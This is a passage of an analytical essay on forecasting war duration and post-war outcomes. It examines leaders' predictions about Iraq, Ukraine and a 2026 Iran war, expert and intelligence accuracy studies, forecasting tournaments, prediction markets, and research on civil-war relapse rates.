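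Even a full probability distribution for each month can't show when a war is likely to end if the months are forecast separately, as they were in the entries to the 2023/24 challenge. A forecast might give a 50% chance of no deaths in March and the same chance for April. The chance that both months are quiet could then be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on whether lulls tend to last. To forecast a war's end, a model would have to produce whole sequences of months and then apply a rule for when a war is over, such as the Correlates of War requirement of a year without sustained fighting. Separate monthly forecasts also can't give the range of likely deaths over a year. The monthly averages add up to the expected toll for the year, but the upper ends of the monthly ranges don't add up to the upper end for the year.

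## Forecasts by leaders, experts, crowds and markets

Models of monthly deaths cannot give a date for a war's end, but presidents, intelligence analysts and gamblers often offer one. People can use information that datasets rarely include, such as a government's plans for the next week. But they also have reasons to distort their forecasts, or to believe ones that suit them.

### What officials forecast and what happened

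In February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told American troops in Italy that the war "could last, you know, six days, six weeks. I doubt six months." In February 2022, US officials thought Kyiv could fall within days of a Russian invasion. On 1 March 2026, the day after the attack on Iran began, President Trump told The New York Times that "we intended four to five weeks". Sherman (2026) includes this remark in *How long will the Iran war last?*, a fact-checker's dated list of such statements.

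| Forecast | End of the opening campaign | End of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003: probably under six months | Fall of Tikrit, 26 days | US withdrawal, 105 months |
| Ukraine, 2022: Kyiv could fall within days | Russian retreat from Kyiv, about five weeks | No end after four years |
| Iran, 2026: four to five weeks | April ceasefire, 38 days | No end after 282 days |

Rumsfeld was right about the opening campaign, and Trump was off by three days. Both were far off about the war as a whole, Trump by a factor of at least eight. In mid-March a White House aide said the Pentagon's own estimate for Iran was four to six weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and the April ceasefire fell within that range. Trump relied on the distinction between the opening campaign and the whole war on 20 April, when he wrote that "from the Military standpoint, it was far faster" than six weeks. The forecast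 for Kyiv was wrong even about the opening campaign.

Trump's end date also kept moving. On day 31 he said US forces could leave within two to three weeks, according to Reuters' *Trump says U.S. could end Iran war in two to three weeks* (2026). In June, CBS News' *When will the Iran war end?* reported that he had insisted almost from the start that the war was nearly over, and was still giving timelines of a few days to a few weeks. A forecast of "a few weeks" repeated every month will eventually be right, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the war will end. In the base-rate calculation for interstate wars, by contrast, the expected remaining time grows as a war goes on.

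### Why leaders' forecasts miss

A public statement about a war's length is partly an attempt to influence people. A leader who promises a short war reassures voters, allies and oil traders, and may persuade the enemy that resistance is pointless, so leaders have little reason to state an honest probability. In the first days of the Iran war, Trump's timelines included "four weeks -- or less", "no time limits" and "whatever it takes", according to Good Morning America (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 2 March that the war might take four weeks, two weeks or six, and that the date could move either way, a forecast that no outcome could have contradicted. The wish to influence people can also push forecasts up. Before the 1991 Gulf War, one analyst forecast heavy losses for the sake of advocacy, as the analyst later admitted.

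Leaders also confuse the length of their own plan with the length of the war. On 11 March Trump told the news site Axios that there was practically nothing left to bomb and that "any time I want it to end, it will end". But Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and could keep tankers away without an air force. His forecast, based on destroyed targets, ignored Iran's willingness to keep fighting. By early September Vice President JD Vance said he did not know if the fighting would end before the November elections and that it depended on Iran, according to IANS's *Iran war may last six months* (2026).

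US intelligence made a similar error about Ukraine. Its analysts had a good count of Russian tanks and knew that an invasion was coming, but they doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. In March 2022 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told Congress that this had been a bad assessment. The will to fight is as hard to measure in advance as the crew skills that made the casualty forecasts of 1991 wrong.

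Friedman (2025) writes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that senior members of the Bush administration put little systematic effort into assessing the long-term risks of invading Iraq. They assumed that US forces could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein had gone. Rumsfeld's "six months" referred to defeating the Iraqi army, and the administration had no comparable estimate for the occupation.

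### The forecasts nobody remembers

Bad war forecasts are easy to list because failures are famous, but some forecasts have been roughly right and others too pessimistic. Before the Six-Day War of 1967, the CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that Israel would beat its Arab neighbours within a week or two. In June 2025 US and Israeli officials expected Israel's campaign against Iran to take weeks rather than days, and it stopped on the twelfth day. Three weeks into the bombing of Afghanistan in 2001, American newspapers were asking if it would become another Vietnam. Kabul fell about two weeks later. The pessimists were wrong about that campaign, but they were partly right in the end, since the insurgency lasted until 2021.

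Nobody has compiled a full list of official forecasts, accurate and inaccurate, so their success rate is not reliably known. As a rough guide, about a quarter of the interstate wars since 1946 in the CSIS count ended within a month, so an official who predicted this before every war would have been right about that often.

Forecasts for the wars that governments start will also tend to be too low, even when the forecasting is unbiased, because governments prefer to start wars that they expect to be short. Suppose a government considers two wars, each of which would last six months. Its analysts, who overestimate as often as they underestimate, forecast three months for the first war and twelve for the second. The government fights only the first, so the one war on record lasts twice as long as forecast.

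Hindsight also distorts how people judge forecasts. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, writes that some people think no reasonable person would have made such optimistic forecasts of how Iraqis would receive US troops, while others think the outcome only looks obvious now (Green (2005), in *The War in Iraq*). Only forecasts written down beforehand, with dates and probabilities, can settle such arguments.

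One pessimistic forecast about Iran has held up so far. On 6 September Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, said the war would probably continue unresolved for another six months. In December it was entering its tenth month, with Washington relying on economic pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war, at 2026-end* (2026). Panetta's forecast needed no special knowledge, though, because an interstate war that has lasted 190 days has roughly a two-in-three chance of lasting another six months, based on interpolation between the published percentiles of the Correlates of War calculation.

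### Experts on conflicts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political experts, collecting 82,361 forecasts from 284 people over about 20 years. Experts working in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader. These results are often overstated. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* says the experts were no more accurate than novices. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, rejects the claim that the study found experts no better than "dart-tossing chimps". The study had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

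That later paper reports forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, when he asked small groups how likely certain countries were to openly acquire nuclear weapons, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 all the outcomes were known. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage.

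The border questions, which are closer to war, covered disputes such as those between Russia and Ukraine, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. Of the 40 borders, 9 changed within 25 years. Errors grew with the time horizon 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, and both groups tended to give change too low a probability. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were tiny, with only nine border specialists, and that respondents answered quickly on a scale that forced them to choose between 0 and 10% for unlikely events. The results are better evidence that long-range skill is possible on some topics than that it is absent on others.

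Their paper also describes an arithmetical mistake that affects forecasts of duration. A war with a 10% chance of ending each month has a 72% chance of ending within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). People who add the monthly chances get 120%, which is impossible, and people who anchor on the first number stay close to 10%. An adviser who gives a sensible figure for next month can therefore give a poor one for next year.

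Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tested a narrower skill, predicting what the parties to a dispute will decide. They disguised eight real conflicts and gave participants three to six possible outcomes for each. Experts in the subject, in conflict or in forecasting made 106 forecasts, and students made 169. Experts with under five years' experience were right 36% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time. Experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence ones 41%, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. With 68 forecasts in one group and 35 in the other, that gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that confident experts did better.

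Green and Armstrong then tried ways of helping people think, including "role-thinking", or imagining oneself in the opponent's position, which Robert McNamara recommended after Vietnam. In structured analogies, each expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how closely each resembles the present one, and notes how it ended. An administrator takes the outcome of the expert's closest match as that expert's forecast. In simulated interaction, people play the parties and negotiate, and the outcome is the forecast.

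| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Students, unaided | 29% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts, role-thinking (nine conflicts) | 31% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, best-placed experts | 60% |
| Simulated interaction | 62% |

The "best-placed" experts in the table had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one (Green and Armstrong, 2007, *Structured analogies for forecasting*). The Wharton article overstates the accuracy of the whole method by giving it as 60%. Simulated interaction probably does well because the players have to respond to each other's moves, whereas someone imagining the opponent's position tends to assume the rest of the situation stays the same.

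These experiments have limited relevance to war. The conflicts included a nurses' strike, a takeover bid and an artists' protest, and only one involved nations preparing for war. Half of the eight expert forecasts for that conflict were right, compared with the one in three expected from guessing. Nobody had to forecast how long a war would last. Role-play is a reasonable way to examine questions such as how Iran might respond to a blockade, but the 62% figure should not be applied to wars.

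### Intelligence analysts and security officials

Intelligence analysts have done much better than Tetlock's experts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports between 2005 and 2011, using subject experts to check what had happened. The forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the overall frequency of the events.

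The analysts were underconfident, which means that events they called likely happened even more often than they said. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by making each probability f more extreme:

t = f^a / [f^a + (1 − f)^a]

Setting the adjustment parameter a to 2.2 changes a forecast of 75% to about 92%. This cut the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the improvement on new ones would probably be smaller.

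Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the questions were hard. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59% had a horizon under six months and 96% under a year. More than half scored 0 or 0.01, meaning that the analysts were nearly certain and right. One published example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, a forecast that someone without an intelligence service could get right most years. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only after the outcomes were known, which makes questions look easier.

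Mandel and Barnes tested this objection on 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They found no support for easy topics explaining the accuracy, and the reports' key judgments were as good as the rest. This answers part of the criticism, but the forecasts still had short horizons, which are the main reason not to expect the 0.074 score to hold when an analyst estimates the length of a war.

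Tetlock and Mellers object that the Brier score penalises a missed war and a false alarm equally, although governments do not consider them equally bad. An analyst whose only wrong forecast was about a third world war would still have an excellent score. A forecaster who gave a high probability to a naval clash that almost happened might deserve more credit than their score reflects.

Security officials do far worse when they answer quickly and outside their own subject. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Participants came from more than 40 NATO and partner countries, and they estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia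 and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50%" to everything, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less sure of every answer. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They were even more overconfident on the forecasts, though those questions may have been harder.

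They also leaned towards believing whatever a question proposed. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. Officials may therefore give a short war a higher chance when asked how likely the war is to be short than when asked how likely it is to be long. Both questions should be asked, preferably of different people.

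Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274. The improvement was statistically clear, but the trained officials still scored worse than they would have by answering "50%" every time. Friedman stresses that the surveys measured intuition rather than considered analysis. That probably explains most of the contrast with the Canadian analysts, who wrote about their own region, took their time and knew that colleagues would review the result. Friedman also summarises other studies of intelligence forecasts, which had mixed results. A study of 199 US judgments on nuclear proliferation found overconfidence that shrank over the years, and another of 99 forecasts found poor calibration overall.

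How a reader should adjust a forecast therefore depends on who made it. Friedman advises treating a quick "90%" as closer to 60%. That rule would have made the Canadian reports less accurate, because their probabilities needed to shift in the opposite direction. Few agencies keep the records that would show which correction their forecasts need.

### Tournaments and the Good Judgment Project

Forecasting tournaments provide such records. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to answer hundreds of forecasting questions that intelligence analysts routinely face. These included the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea and the effects of the Syrian civil war on other countries. The team with the best Brier score would win, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Tetlock and the psychologist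 Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers from around the world.

In the first two years, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that some people were consistently better than others. The better forecasters tended to score higher on reasoning tests, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. The project put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, called superforecasters, into their own teams. Ordinary participants remained somewhat overconfident. Events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

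Over similar horizons, the project's best teams had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts. Tetlock and Mellers also cite a newspaper column according to which the project's methods had reportedly beaten the intelligence community's forecasts. That comparison rests on classified data, so it is weaker evidence than the published scores. Volunteers working from public information were at least competitive with professionals on questions lasting up to a year. Researchers now use similar questions to compare language models with superforecasters.

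Averaging a group's forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel, as they did among the entries in the first VIEWS competition. But when each person knows something different, the average is not extreme enough. Suppose three advisers start from 50%, and each has one independent piece of evidence that raises the chance of a ceasefire to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three pieces would multiply the odds, (7/3)³ = 12.7 to 1, and forecast 93%. If all three had read the same leaked report, 70% would be right. The best way to combine forecasts therefore depends on whether the forecasters disagree because of errors or because they have different information, which an outsider often cannot tell.

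Pooling forecasts does not remove an error that all the forecasters share. In the first days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of thousands of volunteers, thought Kyiv was more likely than not to fall by April 2022. The forecasters had made much the same assumptions about the two armies as officials had. Within weeks they gave the city's fall only a small chance. Daily updates like these are useful to someone following a war, but someone deciding whether to start one has only the first forecast.

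Tournament scores also tend to reward this updating. A question about a ceasefire by 31 December gets easier as the date approaches, and a score averaged over the whole time the question is open mixes hard early forecasts with easy late ones. The most relevant record for a decision about war would be the scores of forecasts of a war's length made before the fighting began. New wars are too rare for anyone to have a long record of that kind.

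### Betting on wars

A prediction market pools judgments through prices. On Polymarket, the largest such site for world events, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 55 cents, traders who think the chance is above 55% have reason to buy and those who think it is lower have reason to sell, so the price settles near their collective estimate, weighted by how much money each will risk.

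On 28 February 2026, as the first strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Polymarket's odds that the Iranian regime would collapse by the end of 2027 were 55%. By 8 June they had fallen to 13%, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026). The article describes these figures as shares of gamblers, but Polymarket's percentages are market prices. Traders also raised their estimate of the regime's chance of surviving the US operation from 59% on the first day to 99% by June. The regime has survived under the late leader's son, and six months after the attack the war had settled into a costly stalemate, according to Daily Sabah's *6 months into Iran war, costly stalemate looks most likely endgame* (2026).

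A fall from 55% to 13% looks like a serious mistake, but it does not prove one. If the prices were always well calibrated, the average of where the price could go next would equal the price today. A contract at 55 cents must eventually either reach $1 or drop to 13 cents on its way to zero. If q is the chance of the drop, then:

0.13 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 0.55

This gives q = 0.52, so even a perfectly calibrated market would see such a fall about half the time. The contract cannot be scored until the end of 2027, but the question on surviving the operation can be scored if the regime's position at the end of June settles it. In that case, the opening price earns a Brier score of 0.17, which is better than a coin toss but much worse than the best tournament teams' scores. One question is little evidence of the market's general accuracy, though the error was in the same direction as the officials'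 early confidence.

Another flaw of long-dated contracts is that they tie up money. In June a trader who was sure the regime would survive could pay 87 cents for a contract returning $1 at the end of 2027, a gain of about 9% a year. At 97 cents the gain would be about 2% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. Unless the site pays interest on the stake, few people will bother to push the price of an unlikely event down to its true level. Markets are therefore worst at measuring small probabilities of distant events, which matter a great deal in decisions about war.

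Thin markets are unreliable at any horizon. If sellers are offering only $2,000 of contracts between 30 and 40 cents, anyone with $2,000 can raise the apparent chance of a ceasefire from 30% to 40%. Other traders have a reason to push the price back, but only if they are paying attention and trust their own estimates. A government or speculator might think a temporary headline is worth the money. The amount of money available near the current price is therefore a better sign of reliability than the total ever bet.

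Markets can in principle forecast a war's duration through contracts with different deadlines. If a contract on a ceasefire by March costs 25 cents, by June 45 cents and by December 65 cents, the prices imply a median between June and December and a 35% chance that the war lasts into the next year. But the forecast depends on how the contract defines the end of the war. In the Iran war, a contract on any ceasefire would have paid out in April, while one that required a lasting halt to strikes would still have been open in December.

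Insiders can make prices more accurate at other traders' expense. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket account turned about $30,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before US forces seized him. The next month Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian over the use of classified information to bet on military operations. Such trades can warn the target of an attack, and the profits give people with secrets a reason to bet on them. Honest traders may also leave a market where they expect to lose to someone who already knows the answer, which reduces trading.

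Inside information is mainly useful for short-term forecasts. An officer may know the date of a strike, and a negotiator may know that a truce is a day away. On 7 April Trump threatened in the morning that "a whole civilization will die tonight" and agreed to a two-week ceasefire in the evening, so what a few people knew that day was more useful than any analysis. Nobody has such knowledge of how long a war will last, because that depends on decisions neither side has yet made.

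## Forecasting what follows a war

Forecasts of a war's aftermath mostly concern four outcomes: a return to war after a period of peace, an armed insurgency against the government or occupying army that the war left in charge, state collapse, and the displacement of people from their homes. A state collapses when its government loses control of most of its territory or stops functioning. Researchers have calculated base rates mainly for renewed war, and mainly for civil wars. For the other outcomes, governments have relied on judgment.

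A country can suffer one of these outcomes without being counted under another. In 2006 violence in East Timor killed 38 people and drove 150,000 from their homes. According to *Why peace endures* (Caplan and Hoeffler, 2017), the Uppsala data do not record it as an armed conflict, perhaps because the violence lacked a formally organised opposition group. A forecast of renewed war that year would have been scored as wrong, though most observers thought the peace had failed.

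### How to calculate a relapse rate

"Relapse rate" can mean two different figures. One is the share of new wars that are relapses, which *Post-Conflict Risks* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom, 2006) puts at around half for civil wars. The other is the share of ended wars that resume, which is the figure a government needs when deciding what to do after a war. If 20 wars end and eight of them resume, while eight wars break out in countries with no recent war, half of the new outbreaks are relapses, but only 40% of the ended wars have resumed.

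That share also needs a time limit, and researchers have to allow for peaces that began too recently to have been tested. The usual method calculates the share of peaces that survive each year and multiplies the results:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of peaces that failed in year i, and nᵢ is the number still intact and under observation when the year began. Caplan and Hoeffler followed 205 peaces after conflicts that ended between 1990 and 2013. In the fourth year, about 160 were still under observation and 16 failed, a loss of 10%, so the share surviving fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. By the end of the fifth year it was 66.3%, a relapse rate of 34%. Dividing the 65 failures by 205 would give 32%, which is too low because it treats a peace that began in 2012 as if it had already lasted five years.

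The UCDP threshold of 25 battle deaths a year also means that a peace is recorded only if it lasts about a year. None of Caplan and Hoeffler's 205 periods of peace failed in the first year, although many ceasefires collapse within days.

Raising the number of deaths required to count a conflict as a war can create relapses in the data. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019) give the example of Colombia in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*. At 25 deaths a year, Colombia had one continuous conflict from 1964 to 2013. At 1,000 deaths a year, it was at war in 1985, 1992, 1994, 1996, 1999 to 2002, and 2004 to 2005, which makes six wars and five relapses. They argue that researchers should ask whether the challenge to the state's authority was ever resolved. On that basis they count four wars in Afghanistan since 1978, where many datasets list one. When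 they repeated several published studies with their own list of wars, the results often weakened or reversed.

### The claim that half of all peaces fail

In 2002 the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler wrote in a World Bank study that a country just out of a conflict faced a 50% risk of another within five years. A 2005 report by Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said that roughly half of countries emerging from war "lapse back into violence within five years" (quoted in Webersik and Levy 2011, *Reducing the risk of conflict recurrence*). The UN also used the figure while preparing to set up its Peacebuilding Commission.

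Webersik and Levy trace a 44% estimate of the risk that war will resume to the World Bank book *Breaking the Conflict Trap*, by Collier, Elliott and colleagues (2003). In 2006 Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom put the risk at 20.6% for the first four years of peace, and two months later they revised that to 23%. According to *What's in a Figure?*, by Suhrke and Samset (2007), few people noticed the lower estimates.

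Suhrke and Samset also made their own count, using the data behind Collier's estimates for 1960 to 1999. Of 49 countries that had a civil war, about half never had another in that period. Twelve, including Algeria (at peace from 1962 to 1991), had a second war after more than five years of peace. Thirteen, or about 26%, had one within five years. This figure is sometimes reported as 23%, which is actually the revised estimate by Collier and colleagues and covers four years, not five.

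The two results agree once they cover the same period. Collier and colleagues put the risk at 23% for the first four years and 40% for the first ten, so about 22% of the peaces that survived four years failed in the next six, or roughly 4% a year. Adding a fifth year at that rate brings the 23% to 26%. (They describe the risk in the last six years as 17% for peaces that had already survived four, but that would make the ten-year risk 36%. The 17% fits only as a share of all peaces.)

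Estimates from the Uppsala data are higher, because they count renewed fighting as a relapse once it causes 25 deaths. The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* puts the relapse rate at one-third within five years of a peace accord. George Frederick Willcoxon, a political scientist at the UN, studied 109 post-war periods since 1970 and put the rate at about half within ten years, counting only wars between the same opponents (*Why do countries relapse into war?*, Good Authority, 2017).

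| Estimate | Relapse within five years | Relapse within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank study, 2002 | 50% | Not given |
| World Bank book, 2003 | 44% | Not given |
| Collier and colleagues, 2006 | About 26% (23% in four years) | 40% |
| Suhrke and Samset | 26% | Not given |
| Caplan and Hoeffler | 34% | 47% |
| University of Birmingham | One-third, after peace accords | Not given |
| Good Authority | Not given | About half |

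Several higher estimates count relapses without a time limit. Walter's *Conflict Relapse and the Sustainability of Post-Conflict Peace* (2012) gives a rate of 57% for 1945 to 2009. *Conflict Recurrence* (Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers, 2016) reports that 159 of 259 conflicts (61%) recurred. *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?* (Jarland, Nygård and colleagues, 2020) found that about half of conflict episodes had recurred but only 35% of pairs of opponents had fought again, because a new rebel group often takes up an old cause. These figures describe the history of civil war well, but a government can't use them to estimate how likely a relapse is during a three-year peacekeeping mission.

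Suhrke and Samset argue that the lower figures point towards less intrusive peacebuilding, but that does not follow from the rate alone. Collier and colleagues note that even their lower estimate of the risk is far above the risk for a typical poor country. The right level of effort also depends on how harmful a relapse would be and how much outsiders can do to prevent one.

### What makes a relapse more likely

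How the war ended is the most useful thing to know. In Caplan and Hoeffler's model, the hazard of relapse was 2.8 times as high after a settlement as after a military victory, and 4.1 times as high when the fighting had faded without either. Fading is the most common ending, at 43% of cases. A hazard ratio HR turns a relapse risk p in the comparison group into:

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^HR

If the overall five-year rate is 34%, these ratios imply a risk of about 13% after a victory, 32% after a settlement and 43% after a war that faded out. The length of the war and the number of battle deaths made no significant difference.

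These numbers make the advantage of victories over peace agreements look more certain than it is, because Caplan and Hoeffler counted ceasefires as settlements. When they separated the two, the hazard after a ceasefire was 3.6 times the hazard after a victory. The hazard after a peace agreement was 2.1 times the hazard after a victory, but that ratio was not significant at the 5% level. In *Sustaining Peace After Civil War* (2025), Gromes studied 48 civil wars that ended between 1990 and 2009 and found that peace agreements held as well as victories. Gromes also found that ceasefires did worse, as Caplan and Hoeffler did, so that finding is safer to use in a forecast.

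Researchers disagree more about peacekeepers. Fortna (2004) estimated in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* that peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by over 55%. Collier and colleagues estimated that doubling spending on UN troops would lower the ten-year risk from 40% to 31%. Caplan and Hoeffler found no significant effect overall, but a large one after settlements. Compared with the hazard of renewed war after a victory, the hazard after a settlement was 2.7 times as high without a UN mission and 44% lower with one. Only 20 of their settlements had a mission. Gromes compared 22 missions and found that small, restrained ones kept the peace only where conditions were already favourable.

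Collier and colleagues found that UN troops tend to go to riskier places, so simply comparing countries with and without them may understate how much they help. An analyst can still use that comparison to forecast relapse into war, as long as the UN keeps choosing its missions in the same way. A government deciding whether to send troops needs to know how much they would help, and these studies can estimate that only roughly.

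Studies conflict on how income and politics affect the risk that war resumes. In the model of Collier and colleagues, doubling a country's income cuts the ten-year risk from 40% to 31%, and ten years of 10% growth cut it to 27%. Willcoxon found no link with income, and found that fast growth raised the risk at first and lowered it only after about 20 months. Collier and colleagues put the risk at 25% under highly repressive governments and 62% under all others, while Willcoxon found that democracies had an 82% lower risk than other regimes. Collier and colleagues found that an election lowered the risk that year and raised it the next, Willcoxon found that a national election in the previous five years lowered it by 56%, and Caplan and Hoeffler found that elections had no effect.

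The number of armed groups is more clearly linked to how long a war lasts than to whether fighting resumes afterward. Caplan and Hoeffler cite research by Desirée Nilsson showing that peace deals signed by every rebel group do not necessarily last longer than deals signed by only some. Whether the former enemies keep separate armies may matter more. Gromes found that separate armies were the most important condition making a new war feasible, though peace sometimes lasted despite them.

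### Few of these models have faced new cases

Neither Collier and colleagues nor Caplan and Hoeffler ran an out-of-sample test, as both fitted their models to all their cases. Overfitting is a real danger, because the main model of Collier and colleagues estimates 15 terms, besides its baseline, from only 33 relapses. They used it to simulate a country with democratic politics, average peacekeeping and a stagnant economy, and got a ten-year risk of relapse of 75%. With four times the peacekeeping money and 10% annual growth, the risk fell to 37%. Because they rest on so few relapses, these percentages should be treated as illustrations.

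Later events provide a small test of the same paper, which is dated August 2006. It ranked the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia and East Timor as much more alarming than Bosnia because of their poverty. Since then, Congo has had repeated wars in its east, while Liberia has stayed at peace, with help from a large UN mission until 2018. East Timor's crisis was already under way when the paper appeared, and Bosnia has had no new war. The ranking was reasonable, but four countries are too few to validate a model.

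Newer research focuses more on prediction. The Birmingham project used machine learning to select factors from large datasets and found that UN leadership of a peace process, together with provisions to include women, lowered the probability of relapse by 37%. If that is a relative reduction from one-third, the risk would be about 21%. *How to Prevent Civil War Recurrence* (2026), the project's book, makes the same case. The project's 14 case studies cover only conflicts that relapsed but eventually ended in a settlement, so they can't show whether peace processes that never succeeded included the same measures.

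*Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) comes closer to a proper test. Its method forecasts a set of possible sequences of peace and conflict for each country, large enough to contain the true sequence at a chosen rate, such as 80%. Separate monthly forecasts can't provide this. The researchers hold back the most recent periods and count how many countries' true sequences fall inside the set. But even if each period is classed only as peace or conflict, six periods allow 64 sequences, and a set of all 64 would always contain the true one, so the size of the set matters as much as the success rate.

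### Iraq: the argument over troop numbers

On 25 February 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq would take "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called such estimates "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to believe that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war, and argued that Iraq had no record of ethnic militias fighting one another as they had in Bosnia.

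The two men used different reference classes. Shinseki had commanded NATO's peacekeepers in Bosnia, where the number of troops needed depended on the number of people to protect. James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, had set out this approach in 1995, noting that Britain had used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. For Iraq's roughly 25 million people, that ratio would be 500,000 soldiers and police. The United States had about 150,000 troops there in mid-2003, or 6 per 1,000 inhabitants.

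Shinseki's estimate of the troops a stable occupation would need remains untested, because the US never sent that many. Most commentators concluded that he had been right, since looting broke out as soon as Baghdad fell and an insurgency followed within months. The ratio of troops to inhabitants also depends on whether local forces are included. By late 2007 there were about 170,000 US troops and, on paper, more than 400,000 Iraqi soldiers and police, or about 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, and violence was falling sharply. But many Sunni tribes had changed sides by then, which may explain as much of the fall as the troop numbers do. In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman compared 171 counterinsurgency campaigns and found that more troops per inhabitant went with more success, but that there was no ratio above which success became likely.

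In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the US intelligence agencies, also gave warnings in two papers on Iraq after Saddam Hussein. It described building a democracy there as a long, difficult and probably turbulent process. It warned that the deeply divided society might turn to violence unless an occupying force prevented it, and that former members of the regime could wage guerrilla warfare. The Senate Intelligence Committee published the papers in 2007. Britain's official inquiry into the war concluded in 2016 that hindsight was not needed to see the risks, because internal strife and al-Qaeda activity had been identified before the invasion.

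These warnings were right about what could happen, but they contained few probabilities and so can't be scored. Whether they came true also depended on decisions nobody had yet made. In May 2003, for example, the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, which put hundreds of thousands of armed men out of work.

### Afghanistan: estimates that shrank too slowly

When President Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that US troops would leave Afghanistan, American officials generally expected the Afghan government to survive for some time. On 23 June the Wall Street Journal reported an intelligence assessment that the government could fall as early as six months after the withdrawal. On 10 August the Washington Post reported that the US military now thought Kabul could fall within 90 days, and some officials thought within a month. The Taliban entered the city on 15 August, before the last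 US troops had left.

| Date of report | Estimate | Implied date | Days forecast | Days that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | As early as six months after withdrawal, then planned for 11 September | March 2022 | 261 | 53 |
| 10 August | Within 90 days | By early November | Up to 90 | 5 |
| 10 August | Within a month, according to some officials | By early September | Up to 30 | 5 |

The August estimates were literally correct, since five days is within 90. But an embassy planning an evacuation would have taken them to mean it had weeks. The June estimate was about five times too long, even though it gave the earliest likely date.

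The Afghan government's survival depended on what its own soldiers expected. A garrison commander who expects the government to fall within weeks has more reason to make a deal with the Taliban than one who thinks it will last two years. Each surrender makes the next more likely. A hazard rate estimated in a quiet month is of little use once surrenders begin, and published estimates of an early collapse may even bring it about sooner.

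Before Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, US intelligence judged that Mohammad Najibullah's government would not survive for long without them. It lasted more than three years, until April 1992, a few months after Soviet aid stopped. American analysts overestimated how long the US-backed government would last in 2021, and a comparison with Najibullah's would have misled them in the same direction. Two cases are too few to provide a base rate for how long a government lasts after its foreign protector leaves.

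### Libya and Syria: what rebel victories leave behind

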